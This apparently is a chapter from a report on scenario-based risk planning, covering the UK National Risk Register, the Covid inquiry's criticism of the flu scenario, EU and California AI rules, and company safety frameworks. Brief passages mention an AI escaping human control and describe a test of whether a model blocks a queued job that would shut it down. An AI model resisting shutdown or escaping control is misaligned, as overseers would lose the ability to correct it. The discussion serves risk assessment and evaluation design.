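Emergency planners often use scenarios more simply, to decide how much to prepare for. The British government does this in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst-case scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the current scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill. A hospital or supermarket chain can use that figure to plan for staff absences without knowing how likely the pandemic is.

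The government also estimates likelihoods, but only after drafting a scenario. The department responsible for the risk writes the draft with help from outside specialists. Under official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible". Officials then assess how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and panels of experts review the results. The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for malicious acts, because such threats change faster.

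Someone has to decide what is plausible before anyone estimates a probability, and this decision largely determines how large a catastrophe the scenario describes. Records of past floods can guide this decision for a flood scenario, but experts' sense of which AI catastrophes are plausible may depend on which stories they have read.

In 2021 the British government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind its 2019 assessment. The academy's *Building resilience*, published in 2023, supports the use of scenarios but warns against putting too much weight on one version of each risk, because another version might need a different response. For example, a plan for a flood in a city may be of little use in a remote valley where the only road is under water.

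Using a single scenario can also understate how likely a type of disaster is. Suppose ten different cyberattacks could each shut down hospitals, and each has a 0.5% chance of happening in a year. If the register includes only one of them, the listed likelihood is 0.5%. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. On the scale the government used at the time, the higher figure would have moved the risk up one category.

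That scale also had a ceiling. In the 2020 register, the highest level of impact began at just over 1,000 deaths in the UK or £10 billion in losses, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everyone in the country would both have scored the maximum for deaths. A scale like this can help local councils plan for floods, but it can't show how much worse an existential catastrophe would be.

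The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. It also wanted decisions to be based mainly on impact and preparedness, and less on likelihood, because estimates of likelihood are often unreliable. It proposed an alternative chart that plots each risk by how much harm it could do and how prepared the country is for it. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would come first, and a risk would move across the chart as preparations improved. The Academy tried this in a workshop on flooding and invited others to test it further.

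### What happened with pandemic flu

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* shows how a reasonable worst case can mislead its users. In 2018, a briefing for Matt Hancock, the new health secretary, described pandemic flu as the government's highest risk. It gave a 3% chance of a pandemic each year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and estimated 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case.

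The 3% is the annual probability of any flu pandemic, but the 750,000 deaths are for an exceptionally bad one. The deadliest of the three pandemics, in 1918, killed about 228,000 people in Britain, though the population was smaller then. Multiplying the two figures would give 22,500 expected deaths a year, which is almost certainly too high. A proper set of risk triplets would list mild and severe pandemics in separate rows, each with its own probability.

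The larger problem was that a coronavirus, not flu, caused the next pandemic. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had relied too much on the flu scenario and had planned to cope with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. The inquiry recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios.

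The government had already made some changes after the Academy's review. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, the National Risk Register now includes variations of a worst case if each would need a different plan. It also treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the country, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies.

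That classification fits some scenarios in expert surveys, such as the slow erosion of institutions, much better than others. An AI system that escaped human control within a week would be a sudden emergency. The UK government partly allows for this by requiring departments to consider how AI could worsen other risks, such as cyberattacks. But a department that considers only its own list of emergencies could still miss a disaster that begins with AI.

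### Choosing tests and warning signs

Scenarios can also help people decide what to measure. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe broadly agreed that benchmarks should match specific scenarios. A general test of writing ability, for example, is a poor measure of fraud risk. The fraud scenario depends mostly on the number of attempts, so a better test would measure how many conversations an AI model can conduct at once without human help.

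Engineers could also base a test on the scheduling program in the 2017 Arizona workshop. They could give an AI model control over a queue of computing jobs, add a job that shuts the model down, and see whether that job ever runs. They don't need to know how likely the full scenario is, because the test takes few resources and a failure would be worth knowing about regardless.

Every scenario also rests on assumptions that can stop being true. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording each assumption, the evidence for it, and how confident people are in it. One assumption in the fraud scenario is that banks stop or recover 60% of fraudulent payments. If that share fell to 50% in a few months, analysts would know that their estimate was out of date and which part to change.

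The workshop participants preferred to update models after such events, or after the release of a much more capable AI, rather than only on fixed dates. The Academy gives similar advice for national risks, pointing out that cyber threats change much faster than floods. An AI risk assessment done every two years could miss several generations of AI systems.

### What the rules and companies require

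The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the whole process. Companies that sign it and build the most advanced models must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

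The Code is much less definite about methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that it calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts don't agree on what qualifies. The estimates can be descriptive, so "moderate" may be as acceptable as "12%". A company can gather information through surveys, expert interviews and panels, among other ways, so it could base its scenarios on a survey of experts, but it doesn't have to.

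California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks. The law covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Losses in the invented fraud scenario total more than $1 billion, but they come from about 54,000 separate thefts, which would be hard to describe as a single event. Like the EU Code, the law leaves most details of the method to the companies.

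AI companies' safety frameworks mostly define dangerous abilities, test for them, and add safeguards when a model gets close to having them. Murray and colleagues object that an ability is only a source of risk. Whether it leads to harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves.

The versions from the first half of 2025 chose which threats to track in different ways:

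| Company | How the 2025 framework selected threats |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Map the most likely and most serious ways to cause harm, and argue that no other threat model carries substantial risk |
| OpenAI | Track harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with earlier technology, and either sudden or impossible to undo |
| Google DeepMind | Identify the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then the minimum abilities a model would need for them |

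None of these rules called for a survey of experts' scenarios or depended on how many experts name a danger. That is mostly sensible, since many experts can worry about something unlikely and overlook a serious danger. But a company that has to argue that it missed no important threat could use a broad survey as evidence. If 200 outside experts described no serious scenario missing from the company's list, its argument would be somewhat stronger, though one convincing scenario that the company had missed would defeat it.

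OpenAI's criteria also limit which survey answers are relevant to its assessment. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the fraud scenario would not qualify. Small harms that accumulate slowly would often be excluded too, because they are neither sudden nor easy to measure. Such criteria keep a company focused on disasters it can test for, but someone else then has to watch for the others.

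### Does planning for worst cases misdirect effort?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the best-known warning against this kind of planning in his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. He argues that when an outcome is vivid and frightening, people focus on how bad it would be and neglect how unlikely it is, so they may accept precautions that do more harm than the danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year.

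Sunstein also points out that precautions have worst cases of their own. A government that considered only the worst outcome of building advanced AI would ban it, because AI might kill everyone. But the same reasoning would also rule out the ban, because AI might have prevented a pandemic that kills everyone. The government can't decide between them without also comparing how likely the two outcomes are.

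But Sunstein accepts that avoiding the worst outcome can be reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities, the outcome is catastrophic, and the precaution doesn't require giving up too much. Supporters of research on AI catastrophes often argue that all three conditions hold.

There is also a mathematical reason to include severe scenarios. Compare the fraud, with an expected loss of $2.1 billion a year, with an AI-designed virus that kills ten million people. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, which puts the damage from the virus at $100 trillion. The expected losses are equal if the virus has this chance of being released in a given year:

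$2.1 billion / $100 trillion = 0.0021%, or about 1 in 48,000

An analyst can make this comparison without an exact probability. An expert who can't choose between 0.1% and 1% a year can still be confident that the chance is greater than 1 in 48,000, in which case the virus deserves more attention than the fraud. If the plausible range runs from one in a thousand to one in a million, the analyst can't yet tell which deserves more attention, and the next task is to narrow that range.

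This calculation compares the sizes of two dangers, but how to divide a budget also depends on what the money can achieve. If $100 million would halve the losses from fraud but reduce the chance of the virus by only a millionth of its value, preventing fraud is the better investment for almost any plausible probability of the virus. Written scenarios help in judging what the money can achieve because they show where a safeguard would act.

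The Academy's proposal to put impact and preparedness first avoids unreliable estimates of likelihood, but it goes too far if planners apply it to every scenario with a probability above zero. The engineer in the first section estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance that self-copying machines would destroy all life. No country is prepared for that, so it would rank first, and anyone could displace it by inventing a worse scenario. The Academy accepts that likelihood still matters when a country can't quickly build up its response.

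Planners can often reduce their reliance on probability estimates by choosing measures that work in many scenarios. The British government already prepares for consequences that different disasters share, such as the loss of essential services. A hospital's backup generator is useful after a storm, a cyberattack or an AI system's mistake, so the probability of each hardly affects the decision to buy one. A bunker for surviving an AI takeover would be useful in far fewer cases, so anyone proposing to build one with public money should have to show that a takeover is likely enough, and the bunker effective enough, to justify the cost.
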